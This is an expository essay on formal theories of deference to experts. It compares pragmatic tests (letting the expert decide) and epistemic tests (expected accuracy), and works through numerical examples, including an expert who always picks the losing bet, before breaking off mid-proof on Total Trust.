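# Betting against an expert known to choose wrongly: pragmatic and epistemic tests of deference

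## What it is to defer to an expert, and two ways to test it

To defer to someone, in the everyday sense, is to let their judgement replace your own. Philosophers often discuss laypeople deferring to scientists. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, surveys their disputes about whether an expert is anyone with the public standing of one or only someone with a reliable record, and about whether a layperson should give expert testimony a lot of weight or set their own judgement aside altogether. Formal epistemologists, who model opinions as probabilities, ask a narrower question, which is what relation must hold between a person with definite degrees of confidence and a source of opinions for the person to count as deferring to the source.

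*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "expert" for people who are smarter and better informed than you, and also for your current evidence or the objective chances of events. It ties deference to two conditions. The first is that you would rather have the expert choose for you, and the second is that you expect the expert's opinions to be more accurate than your own. It takes some technical tools to tell whether these conditions are equivalent.

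### States, credences and letting the expert decide

A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent, the person deciding whether to defer, is the organiser of a village fair, and her credence in rain tomorrow is 0.5. A weather forecaster has already formed an opinion, but she hasn't heard it. She knows that his credence in rain is either 0.8 or 0.2, and she thinks these are equally likely. She also thinks he is well calibrated, so her credence in rain given that his is 0.8 is also 0.8, and likewise for 0.2.

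A state is one complete way things might be, including both the weather and what the expert thinks, so the fair has four states. The organiser has two options. Holding the fair outdoors is worth 10 to her if the day is dry and −10 if it rains, while holding it in the village hall is worth 2 either way. In general, an option is a payoff for each state, and a decision is a set of options.

The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs, weighted by credence. For the organiser, the outdoor option has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, and the hall has an expected value of 2, so left to herself she books the hall. A person's estimate of any quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres, is the same kind of average.

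Letting the expert decide means that in each state the agent takes the option with the highest expected value, calculated from the expert's credences in that state and the agent's own payoffs. For example, a forecaster with credence 0.8 in rain gives the outdoor fair an expected value of −6 and picks the hall. With credence 0.2, he gives it an expected value of 6 and picks outdoors.

| State | Organiser's credence in the state | Forecaster's credence in rain | Forecaster's choice | Payoff |
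|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, forecaster at 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Hall | 2 |
| Dry, forecaster at 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Hall | 2 |
| Rain, forecaster at 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Outdoors | −10 |
| Dry, forecaster at 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Outdoors | 10 |

By the organiser's own credences, handing over the decision is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = 4, twice what she expects from deciding alone. She still prefers this arrangement even though it leaves her with a soaked fair in the third state, because she has to judge it in advance. *Local Trust* stresses that you choose whether to delegate before you find out the expert's credences.

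"The forecaster's credence in rain" is a description, like "the winning lottery number", and it refers to 0.8 in two of the states and 0.2 in the other two. The organiser's own credence in rain is 0.5 in all four, and she knows it. Dorst and colleagues write π for the agent's credences, which are a particular set of numbers, and P for the expert's credences, whatever those turn out to be. Pw stands for the credences the expert has in state w. The agent's credences need not be among the candidates for the expert's. For example, you can be sure that someone else is the best-informed person in the room without knowing who it is.

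### Reflection, and why modest experts break it

The simplest theory of deference is copying. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, illustrates it with a forecaster too: given that her probability for rain is 60%, his is also 60%. In symbols, for any proposition q and any credences ρ that the expert might have:

**Reflection:** π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q)

The bar means "on learning that". The organiser satisfies the principle because, on learning that the forecaster's credence is 0.8, she divides 0.4 by (0.4 + 0.1) and also arrives at 0.8. The name comes from a principle about your own future opinions. As Elga explains, that principle tells you to treat your future self as an expert.

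Her forecaster may be unsure about the weather, but he is certain what he himself thinks about it. An expert is modest if it is not certain that its own opinions are the expert's opinions. For example, "the expert" can be whatever credences your evidence makes rational. This expert can be modest when the evidence is ambiguous, because you may then be rationally unsure what it is rational to believe. Dorst and colleagues give a two-state example, which we can picture as a letter that is either genuine (state a) or forged (state b). The handwriting supports slightly different opinions in the two states, but even a careful reader couldn't be sure which opinion it supports.

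| | Credence in a | Credence in b |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's credences in state a | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Expert's credences in state b | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In state a, the rational credence that the letter is genuine is 0.7. But it is also rational in state a to give credence 0.3 to being in state b, where the rational credence that the letter is genuine would be 0.4. So someone with the credences in the first row thinks the second row might be the correct one.

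No agent can apply Reflection to such an expert. Write Pa for the first row and take q to be the proposition that the expert's credences are Pa:

- By the laws of probability, π(P = Pa | P = Pa) = 1.
- By Reflection, π(P = Pa | P = Pa) = Pa(P = Pa) = 0.7.

The same contradiction arises for every modest candidate to which the agent gives any credence. Dorst and colleagues conclude that Reflection cannot be the full theory of deference, because they think it is clearly possible to defer to an expert who might be modest. One could instead conclude that nobody may defer to such an expert.

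The philosophers Ned Hall, David Lewis and Adam Elga defended a repair:

**New Reflection:** π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ)

When you learn that the expert's credences are ρ, you adopt the credences she would have if she learned this too. A modest expert doesn't already know that her credences are ρ, so an agent who reasons from this fact has information the expert has not taken into account, and should not copy opinions formed without it. Elga gives an everyday example. Suppose you have secretly been seeding the clouds, and your forecaster, unaware of this, puts rain at 5%. You should adopt roughly the credence she would have if someone told her about the seeding, rather than 5%. Lewis made this change to his principle about objective chance in 1994. Vranas (2004), in *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too*, recounts that Lewis was uneasy about it because the simpler, older principle seemed to him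 "the key to our concept of chance".

With the letter, New Reflection is a very weak constraint. If the expert in state a learns that its credences are the expert's, its credence in a rises from 0.7 to 1, since the expert has those credences only in state a. The agent draws the same inference whatever her initial credences, so every agent satisfies the principle here. The principle constrains what she thinks of the expert's opinions after this correction, but hardly constrains what she thinks of the uncorrected opinions. Under this principle, an agent can even count as deferring to an expert who she knows will take the losing side of a bet.

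### The pragmatic test

A different approach grew out of a puzzle about evidence. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each correctly reflects how far its own evidence supports the horse's winning. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note that compared choosing now with making a free observation first and then choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reconstructs his proof.

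We can illustrate the proof with the fair, treating the forecast as the observation. For each forecast, we multiply its probability by the expected value of each option given that forecast to get the option's contribution. For a forecast of 0.8, the hall contributes 1 and outdoors −3. For a forecast of 0.2, the hall contributes 1 and outdoors 3. If we choose now, we add up each option's contributions and take the larger total, which is 2, for the hall. If we listen first, we take the better option under each forecast and then add, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. A sum of maxima can never be smaller than the maximum of the sums, so free information never lowers expected value. The two figures are equal only when a single option is best under every possible observation. Good's forerunners include Frank Ramsey, in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in a 1931 paper.

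Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spelled out the proof's assumptions. Making the observation must not itself alter anything that matters to the payoffs. The person must also be certain that she will update correctly on the result and then choose the best option. The theorem does not apply to someone who expects to act like Skyrms's "compulsive loser", who updates correctly and then picks the worst option available. Other assumptions can be dropped. The change of opinion can come from a vague impression, or from merely thinking the matter over, and Good's result still holds as long as the person's present credences obey a form of Reflection towards her later ones.

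Huttegger (2014), in *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge*, argued in the opposite direction, deriving Reflection from the postulate that a genuine learning experience cannot foreseeably lead to worse decisions. Huttegger also derived Reflection from the aim of minimising expected inaccuracy, so concern with decisions and concern with truth each led to the same principle.

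In this tradition the expert is your own later self, and as long as the expert is certain to be immodest, obeying Reflection and preferring to hand over every decision amount to the same thing. The fair shows why one direction holds. Given either forecast the organiser shares the forecaster's credences, so whatever he picks is also best by her lights. With modest experts Reflection is out of reach, but the preference for handing over still makes sense. The economist John Geanakoplos was effectively the first to study when modest credences can satisfy it, in 1989. Kevin Dorst proposed a theory of deference along these lines in 2020, and Dorst and colleagues generalised it. To defer, on their account, is to be willing to give the expert power of attorney:

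**Value**, the pragmatic test, requires that, in every decision, Eπ(S) ≥ Eπ(O) for every option O, where S is the strategy of letting the expert decide.

Both sides of the inequality use Eπ, expected value by the agent's credences π, so she evaluates her own choice and the expert's by the same credences. The comparison leaves out a third arrangement, in which she hears the expert's credences and then chooses for herself. She would expect to do at least as well that way as under either of the others, since she could still follow the expert or ignore him. Dorst and colleagues also show that Value is equivalent to Total Trust, a condition on the agent's estimates.

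Few real experts deserve power of attorney on every subject. You might let a weather forecaster decide whether you hold a picnic, but decide for yourself whether to eat the old bananas in your kitchen. To test deference about the weather alone, we can replace "every decision" in the test with "every decision whose payoffs depend only on the weather."

### The epistemic test

Someone who cares only about the truth can ask whether she expects the expert to be closer to it than she is. The best-known measure of this distance is the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.8 in rain scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. The organiser's credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not it rains. She expects the forecaster to score 0.8 × 0.04 +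 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, so by this measure she expects him to be more accurate than she is.

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that every credence function expects itself to do better than any fixed rival. A little algebra shows why. A person whose credence in rain is p expects a credence of x to score

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

and this is smallest when x equals p and at no other point. The rival has to be fixed, a particular number such as 0.8. "Whatever the forecaster thinks" is not a particular number, and so the organiser can expect it to beat her own credence without any conflict with strict propriety. (Some authors call this property of scores "immodesty". It has nothing to do with whether an expert is modest.)

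If the inaccuracy measure were not strictly proper, the test would count the wrong people as experts. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in rain and measures inaccuracy by plain distance from the truth. She expects her own credence to score 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Someone who knows nothing more than she does, but rounds her 0.7 up to certainty, has an expected score of 0.3, so he looks like an expert. Under the Brier score, which squares the distance, he does worse than she does, with an expected score of 0.3 against her 0.21. This matches her view of him as a decision-maker, because he would pay 0.8 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and she expects that purchase to lose 0.1.

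The idea extends from credences to estimates. A proposition can be treated as a quantity that is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, and a credence is an estimate of that quantity. A score measures how far an estimate of a quantity, such as rainfall or the price of a house, is from the actual value. The score is strictly proper if everyone expects their own estimate to score better than any other fixed estimate. I(π) is the inaccuracy of the agent's estimate of a quantity, and I(P) is the inaccuracy of the expert's estimate, whatever that estimate is.

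The epistemic test, **Epistemic Value**, requires the agent to expect the expert's estimate of every quantity to be at least as accurate as her own, on every reasonable score I of inaccuracy: Eπ(I(P)) ≤ Eπ(I(π)), with equality only if she is certain that the expert's estimate is the same as hers.

Dorst and colleagues count any strictly proper score for estimates as reasonable if it meets a technical continuity requirement. Other philosophers would accept fewer scores, and some would accept only the Brier score.

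### One failure is enough

Both tests begin with "for every", so a single decision or a single score is enough to show that an agent does not defer. Finding bets she would leave to the expert, however many, does not prove that she defers.

Suppose the organiser consults a second forecaster, whose credence in rain is also either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. This forecaster is overconfident, so she puts rain at only 0.6 given that his credence is 0.8, and at 0.4 given that it is 0.2. She can bet 1 at even odds on either rain or dry weather. Her expected gain is 0 if she chooses the side herself and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if he chooses, so she would gladly let him choose for this bet.

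If she is now offered a ticket that costs 0.7 and pays 1 if it rains, she would decline it and keep her 0. He would buy it whenever his credence is 0.8. She expects that to happen half the time and to lose 0.1 on average when it does, so letting him decide has an expected value of −0.05. This is worse than declining, so she does not defer to him. He also fails the epistemic test, because his expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, which is worse than her 0.25. He is still worth listening to, because learning that his credence in rain is 0.8 should raise hers from 0.5 to 0.6.

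## The expert who always takes the losing bet

The overconfident forecaster still wins most of his even bets. In a starker example from Dorst and colleagues, the expert picks the losing side of an even bet every time. There are two states, a and b. The agent has credence 0.5 in each, and the expert has credence 0.2 in whichever is actual.

| | Credence in a | Credence in b |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's credences in state a (Pa) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
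| Expert's credences in state b (Pb) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Agent's credences in either state (π) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Dorst's *Evidence*, where the example originated, includes a story that shows who could have such opinions. Two colleagues, Sybil and Phan, have the same evidence, and one of them, the diligent one, has responded to it correctly. Neither knows which of them that is, and each is 0.9 confident that it is the other. If we lower the 0.9 to 0.8, we get the table above. "The expert" means whichever of the two is diligent. In state a that is Sybil, who gives credence 0.8 to b, and in state b it is Phan, who gives credence 0.8 to a.

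The agent is a third person who knows all of this but has no inside information and no idea which of the two is diligent. She, Sybil and Phan are all certain that the state is a or b, and none of them is certain of anything stronger.

### Two complaints about the expert

Suppose the agent must bet 1 at even odds on either a or b. To let her leave the choice to the expert, Sybil and Phan each write down the side they would take and seal it in an envelope. A manager who knows which of them is diligent opens that person's envelope and places the bet.

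By Sybil's credences, a bet on a has an expected value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 and a bet on b has an expected value of 0.6, so she writes "b". Phan's credences are reversed, so he writes "a". If Sybil is diligent, the state is a and the manager bets on b. If Phan is diligent, the state is b and the manager bets on a. The bet loses either way, so delegating yields −1 for certain. If the agent picks a side herself, her expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

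Dorst and colleagues' pragmatic complaint is that the agent would rather decide for herself than let the expert decide. She might lose too, but she cannot think she is certain to lose, because she knows which side she will take and gives it an even chance of winning.

The agent loses by delegating only because the expert picks the worse bet. The expert has the same options as she has, with the same payoffs, and nobody penalises the agent for delegating. Dorst contrasts this with a threat to drain your bank account if your credences are rational. Under that threat, being rational would leave you worse off only because someone has attached a penalty to it.

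The epistemic complaint is about accuracy rather than bets. Whichever state is actual, a or b, the agent's credence in it is 0.5 and the expert's is 0.2, so the agent is closer to the truth. By the Brier score, her inaccuracy is 0.25 and the expert's is 0.64.

Dorst's original version also lets people decline to bet, which makes the two complaints look even more alike. Declining pays 0 in both states and the expert's choice pays −1 in both, so this fixed action is certain to do better than the expert's. Likewise, a fixed credence of 0.5 is closer to the truth than the expert's in both states.

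The expert can fail both tests even if the agent isn't closer to the truth in every state. Consider an agent whose credence in a is 0.1. If a is actual, she is further from the truth than the expert, whose credence in a is then 0.2. But she expects her own credence to have a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, against 0.64 for the expert's. She would also much rather choose her own bet, since betting on b is worth 0.8 to her and delegating is still worth −1. Only an agent whose credence in a lies between 0.2 and 0.8 is certain to be more accurate than the expert.

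### Why New Reflection does not rule this expert out

The agent satisfies New Reflection even though she is certain that the expert will back the wrong side. The reason is the same as with the letter. On learning that the expert's credences are Pa, the agent becomes certain of a. Sybil would too, because she would realise that she is the diligent one. In symbols, π(a | P = Pa) = 1 = Pa(a | P = Pa), and the same reasoning applies to b.

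Dorst and colleagues explain how this can happen with a reformulation from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. The *informed* expert has the credences that the expert would have after learning what the expert's credences are. New Reflection is equivalent to ordinary Reflection towards the informed expert. Here the informed Sybil is certain of a and the informed Phan is certain of b, whatever credences they started with.

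Swapping the first two rows of the table makes each colleague 0.8 confident of being the diligent one. The expert then has credence 0.8 in the true state and wins every even bet. By the same calculation, the agent also satisfies New Reflection towards this expert, so satisfying it leaves open whether the expert wins or loses these bets.

We could try to strengthen the principle by applying it to the candidate experts as well as to the agent. Dorst and colleagues point out that this is generally more demanding. But it makes no difference here, because Sybil and Phan would agree about everything if they learned which of them was diligent.

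A second rule also lets this expert through. It requires your credence in a proposition to equal your estimate of the expert's credence in it. One source that Dorst and colleagues cite for this rule is the philosopher Jenann Ismael, who in *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* denies that using information about chance requires you to conditionalise on a theory of chance. The rule fits that outlook, since it requires only an average over what the expert might think. The agent's estimate of the expert's credence in a is

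0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5,

which is her own credence in a. The calculation for b is the same. An average of this kind does not record whether the expert's high credence goes with the truth or with the falsehood, so swapping the rows again changes nothing. This rule is at least sensitive to the agent's opinions. Someone with credence 0.1 in a would estimate the expert's credence at 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74 and so would break it.

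Dorst and colleagues conclude that neither rule is sufficient for deference. The agent satisfies both rules, but they think a complete theory should imply that she does not defer to this expert.

They do accept New Reflection as a necessary condition, and they prove that anyone who would hand over every decision must satisfy it. An agent who violates it might, for example, have credence 0.5 in some proposition q on learning that the expert's credences are ρ, while the expert, on learning the same thing, would have credence 0.7. Suppose a ticket costs 0.6 and pays 1 if q is true, with the sale void unless the expert's credences are ρ. An expert with those credences will buy the ticket, because the purchase matters only if the credences are ρ, and the expert gives q a probability of 0.7 on that supposition. The agent expects to lose 0.1 if the sale stands, and nobody gains or loses anything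 if it doesn't, so she would rather decline the ticket herself than let the expert decide.

### What a defender of New Reflection can say

A defender can accept everything in the example and still deny that it counts against the principle. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, imagines a panel of purported experts called Cassandra, Merlin and Sherlock. Supposing that Sherlock is the true expert, you should believe what he would believe on the same supposition. This rule determines what you should think once you learn who the expert is, and it gives the right answer about Sybil and Phan. If the agent learns that the expert's credence in a is 0.2, she should become certain of a.

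It is also not always a mistake to become confident of a claim because the expert doubts it. Elga defends a similar pattern in someone looking at an unmarked clock. If this person learned that the ideal credence in a certain claim is 66%, they would have conclusive evidence that the claim is true.

This is a good defence of New Reflection as one condition on deference among several, but it is less help to anyone who wants it to be the only condition. Elga presents the principle as the way your opinions about what it is rational to believe constrain your other opinions. If there is no other constraint, it is permissible to be certain that the rational opinion on some question points away from the truth.

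Dorst suggests that deference has two requirements, and that New Reflection covers only the first. First, you should respond to new information as the expert would, using the expert like a hiker's guidebook, which gives directions once you know where you are. Second, the expert's opinions should track the truth without your having to add anything, as a compass shows which way is north. Dorst states the second requirement as a principle called Reliance: learning that the expert has at least a certain credence in a proposition should never make you less confident of it. The agent here violates Reliance, because her credence in a drops from 0.5 to 0 when she learns that the expert's is at least 0.8.

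The defender might instead say that no genuine expert could have opinions like these. Dorst and colleagues concede that this may be true on some readings of "the expert". If the expert is objective chance, for instance, the correct account of chance might rule such opinions out. But they see no obstacle if the expert is simply "the fool". The defender would also have to explain what rules this structure out for genuine experts, and New Reflection can't be the explanation, since the agent satisfies it.

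A defender could insist that the agent *does* defer, since she lets the expert's opinions settle hers as soon as she learns them, but this risks becoming a dispute about a word. Dorst and colleagues use "deference" for the relation that your opinions should have to things like the chances and your evidence, and they say that they are not analysing an everyday notion. The question is then whether being able to work out the truth from an expert's opinions is enough for deference in this sense, and this expert makes it hard to say yes.

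Lasonen-Aarnio (2015), in *New Rational Reflection and Internalism about Rationality*, argues that New Reflection is instead too strong, because it faces counterexamples and puts controversial limits on the situations people can be in. Her objection is also a problem for Dorst and colleagues. Anyone who would defer on every decision has to satisfy New Reflection, so a rational person who violates it with respect to her own evidence would also refuse to defer to that evidence on every decision.

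### Ignore, obey or reverse

Suppose instead that the manager opens the diligent person's envelope, shows the agent what is inside, and then lets her bet. If she sees "b", Sybil must have written it, so the state is a and the agent bets on a. If she sees "a", she bets on b. She now has three policies to compare.

| Policy | Payoff in a | Payoff in b | Expected value for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
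| Ignore the expert and bet on a | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Obey the expert | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Learn the expert's pick and take the other side | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The envelope is worth as much to her as a note telling her the true state. The expert is a perfect source of information but a terrible decision-maker. Similarly, a hiker can navigate by a compass that always points south if she knows about the fault, but an autopilot that assumed the compass pointed north would steer in the wrong direction.

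None of this conflicts with Good's theorem about free information, which concerns people who follow the third policy and update before they choose. The agent who obeys skips updating and acts on opinions she would reject as soon as she learned what they were.

Reversing the expert's pick is the right policy only if the expert tends to be wrong, not if the picks are merely uninformative. Suppose the expert's pick wins with probability r, whichever state is actual. Obeying is then worth 2r − 1, reversing is worth 1 − 2r, and ignoring the pick is worth 0. If the expert picks by tossing a coin, r = 0.5 and all three policies are worth 0. If the expert wins a quarter of the time, reversing is worth 0.5 and obeying is worth −0.5. Egan and Elga (2005) draw this distinction for our own faculties in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*. Learning that a faculty is unreliable, meaning that it doesn't track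 the truth very well, calls for an extremely different response from learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to go wrong.

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) formally models both responses to mistrust. Its agents give less credit to evidence from people whose beliefs are further from their own. In one version, sufficiently mistrustful agents "anti-update", so that evidence for a claim makes them less confident of it. In another, they ignore the evidence. By the arithmetic above, reversing helps only if the source is wrong more often than right, and someone's disagreeing with you does not show that.

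The agent isn't alone in refusing to delegate, because Sybil and Phan would refuse as well. Suppose that the state is a, so that Sybil is in fact the expert. By her credences, the bet she favours has an expected value of 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. The policy "do what the expert recommends" pays −1 in both states, so its expected value by her credences is

0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.

The policy would in fact lead to the bet she favours. But she thinks it 0.8 likely that Phan is the expert, in which case she would bet on a and lose under the policy. She also sees that if she is the expert, her own pick will lose. So she is happy to bet on b when the bet is described as "b", but she would pay to avoid it when it is described as "whatever the expert recommends". Dorst makes the same point with a dialogue in which Phan says that he probably ought to judge that he is the diligent one, but that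 this judgement would most likely be wrong.

Only learning which of them is diligent would correct their opinions. Both already know that the expert is always wrong, so warning them about it would not help.

### Changing the price of the bet

So far the stakes have been even, but an expert who does badly at one price might do well at another, as the overconfident forecaster did. We can check whether there is any price at which the agent should let this expert decide whether to buy a ticket.

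A ticket costs t and pays 1 if a is true and nothing otherwise. The agent has credence 0.5 in a. Deciding for herself, she buys the ticket if t is below 0.5, for an expected gain of 0.5 − t. At higher prices she declines and gets 0. The expert's credence in a is 0.2 if a is true and 0.8 if it is false. At prices below 0.2 the expert buys in both states, and at prices above 0.8 the expert buys in neither. In between, the expert buys only in state b, where the ticket is worthless.

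| Price of the ticket | Expert buys in | Expected gain if the expert decides | Expected gain if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | both states | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | b only | −0.15 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | b only | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | b only | −0.35 | 0 |
| 0.9 | neither state | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 0.5, the loss is smaller than in the even bet, because this ticket has lower stakes and the expert can decline it in state a instead of having to bet on b. The agent never does better by delegating. At extreme prices she does equally well either way, because the expert makes the same choice in both states and she would make that choice herself.

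The result doesn't depend on the numbers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Let p be the agent's credence in a. Let A be the probability that the expert buys the ticket if a is true, and B the probability that the expert buys it if a is false. A purchase gains 1 − t in the first case and loses t in the second, so delegating is worth

pA(1 − t) − (1 − p)Bt.

Suppose that every credence in a that the expert might have when a is true is lower than every credence the expert might have when a is false. If the price is low enough for the expert to buy in some state where a is true, the expert also buys in every state where a is false. So B is at least as large as A at every price. Putting A in place of B can then only increase the value of delegating, which means that delegating is worth at most

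pA(1 − t) − (1 − p)At = A(p − t).

Since A lies between 0 and 1, this is at most the larger of p − t and 0, which is what the agent gets by deciding for herself. The same argument applies to tickets that pay if b is true.

The proof requires only that B be at least as large as A, so it also covers an expert whose credence is unrelated to the truth. Suppose the expert tosses a coin to choose between credence 0.2 and 0.8 in a. At a price of 0.3, this expert buys the ticket half the time, so delegating cuts the agent's expected gain from 0.2 to 0.1. Such an expert will not lose every bet, but the agent still has no reason to delegate at any price.

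The argument also connects the two complaints, because strictly proper scores for a credence amount to weighted averages of losses on tickets like these. An expert who does no better than the agent at any ticket price therefore cannot get a better score.

It would not be enough for the expert's credence in a to be lower *on average* when a is true. Suppose that when a is true, the expert has credence 0.9 with probability 0.3 and credence 0.1 with probability 0.7, for an average of 0.34, and that when a is false, the expert always has credence 0.5. At a price of 0.7, the expert buys the ticket only with credence 0.9, which happens only when a is true. An agent at 50-50 would decline the ticket herself and get nothing, but leaving the purchase to the expert is worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 to her.

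## Two experts you would let decide without copying their opinions

Sybil and Phan are much better guides if each is fairly confident of being the diligent one. Suppose Sybil is now 0.9 confident that she is, and Phan is 0.8 confident that he is. "The expert" still means whichever of them is in fact diligent, and the agent still has credence 0.5 in each state. Dorst and colleagues use these numbers to show that you can defer to an expert who is unsure of being the expert.

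| | Credence in a | Credence in b |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's credences in state a (Sybil's) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expert's credences in state b (Phan's) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Agent's credences in either state | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As with any modest expert, the agent can't satisfy Reflection. If she learned that the expert's credences were Sybil's, she would be certain of a, but Reflection would require her to be 0.9 confident.

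The agent should still let the expert place the even bet. In state a, Sybil values a bet on a at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so she picks a and wins. In state b, Phan values a bet on b at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so he picks b and wins. Delegating is worth 1 for certain, while the agent's own choice is worth 0.

We need to check every decision, not just one bet, and we can do so all at once because in both states the expert is more confident of the truth than the agent is. Suppose the state is a, and the expert and the agent would pick different options. Let g be how much more the expert's pick pays in a, and h how much more it pays in b. Either number can be negative. The average of g and h, weighted by the expert's credences, is at least 0, or the expert would have picked the other option. Weighted by the agent's credences, it is at most 0. The expert's average gives more weight to g and is at least as high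 as the agent's, so g can't be smaller than h. That makes g at least as large as the expert's average, so g can't be negative. The expert's pick therefore pays at least as much as the agent's in state a, and the same reasoning works for b.

The epistemic test gives the same result. When scored on whether a is true, the expert has a Brier score of 0.01 in state a and 0.04 in state b, while the agent's is 0.25 in both. With only two states, raising a person's credence in the actual state moves their estimate of any quantity towards its actual value, which improves their score under every strictly proper scoring rule.

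The rule that your credence should equal your estimate of the expert's credence wrongly accepted the expert who always loses, and now it wrongly rejects this one. It does so because the agent's estimate of the expert's credence in a is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, while her own credence is 0.5.

### The same expert and a different agent

In the letter example, the expert's credence that the letter is genuine (state a) is 0.7 if it is genuine and 0.4 if it is forged. An agent whose own credence is 0.5 should let this expert decide everything, for the reason just given.

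Suppose an agent's credence in a is 0.9. She would leave an even bet to the expert, because the expert is sure to win it and her own bet on a is worth only 0.8. But suppose she is offered a ticket that costs 0.8 and pays 1 if the letter is genuine. If she decides for herself, she buys it and expects to gain 0.1. If the expert decides, she gets 0, because the expert's credence in a is below 0.8 in both states and the expert declines the ticket. She therefore doesn't defer to this expert. She also expects her own credence to be slightly more accurate, with an expected Brier score of 0.09 compared with 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.097 for the expert's.

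So the verdict depends on the agent as well as the expert. Anyone whose credence in a lies between 0.4 and 0.7 passes both tests. An agent outside that range is more confident that a is true, or that it is false, than the expert could be.

The agent at 0.9 would also be open to a sure loss if she were going to adopt the expert's credences tomorrow. Today she would pay 0.85 for the ticket. Tomorrow her credence in a would be 0.7 or 0.4, so she would sell the ticket for 0.8, losing 0.05 whatever the truth about the letter. Dorst and colleagues prove that, in general, if you are going to adopt an expert's credences, someone can guarantee you a loss of this kind, even though you are free not to bet both times, exactly when you fail the pragmatic test.

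### Simple Trust and Total Trust

Nobody can check every decision one by one, so it would help to have a condition on the agent's opinions alone. Dorst's first proposal was:

**Simple Trust:** π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every proposition q and every threshold t.

In words, if you learn that the expert's credence in q is at least t, your own credence in q is then at least t. The agent at 0.9 violates this. The expert's credence that the letter is forged is at least 0.3 in both states, so the agent learns nothing from being told this, and her own credence that it is forged stays at 0.1, below 0.3. Applied to the negation of q, the principle also covers low credences, so if you learn that the expert's credence in q is at most t, yours is then at most t.

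The words "at least" make room for modesty. Suppose Sybil, the expert, learns that the expert's credence in a is at least 0.9. This is news to her, and it raises her credence from 0.9 to 1, which is still at least 0.9. Dorst and colleagues find it plausible that such news can only push an expert's credence further in the same direction. The agent can then follow the expert across the threshold without worrying about what the expert has overlooked.

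Their own principle extends the condition from propositions to quantities. Write E(X) for the expert's estimate of a quantity X, whatever that estimate is.

**Total Trust:** Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

If you totally trust a surveyor and learn that she estimates a house's price at 300,000 or more, your estimate should also be at least 300,000. Since propositions count as quantities, anyone who satisfies Total Trust also satisfies Simple Trust. With only two states, the principles are equivalent, because every quantity is then a fixed sum plus some number of tickets on one of the states. With three or more states, Total Trust is more demanding.

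It would be too strong to require the agent to share every feature that she learns the expert's opinions have. Suppose a referee saw whether the ball crossed the line, and you learn only that he is certain one way or the other. You shouldn't become certain yourself, and even Reflection doesn't require you to. Your credence can be an average of the opinions he might have, and an average of two extreme opinions needn't be extreme. Thresholds don't have this problem, because an average of estimates that are all at least t is also at least t, and likewise for estimates below t.

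### Why Total Trust is equivalent to handing over every decision

Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent passes the pragmatic test if and only if she totally trusts the expert.

If she doesn't totally trust the expert, then for some quantity X and threshold t, learning that the expert's estimate of X is at least t would leave her estimate below t. Suppose she can receive either X or a fixed sum slightly below t. If the sum is close enough to t, the expert takes X exactly when the expert's estimate is at least t, and in those cases she expects X to be worth less than the sum. Otherwise the expert takes the sum. She would therefore rather take the sum than let the expert choose.

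For the agent at 0.9, X can be a ticket that pays 1 if the letter is forged, and the sum can be 0.25. The expert takes the ticket in both states, but the agent thinks it is worth 0.1.

The other half of the proof assumes that there is a decision the agent would rather make herself, and shows that she violates Total Trust in at least one case. An option's *margin* is its payoff minus the payoff of the expert's pick. The margin is a quantity, so the agent and the expert both have estimates of it. The "candidates" are the sets of credences that the agent thinks the expert might have.

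1. Since she would rather decide for herself, there is some option whose margin she estimates to be above 0. If every candidate's estimate of that margin were 0 or less, Total Trust would require hers to be 0 or less as well. So either she has already violated Total Trust, or some candidate's estimate is above 0.
2. In the second case, search through all the candidates and all the options for the highest estimate of any margin, and call it m. To get margins, a candidate subtracts the same amount from the value of every option, namely its estimate of what the expert's pick will pay. So the option with the highest margin by a candidate's credences is also the option that this candidate would pick.
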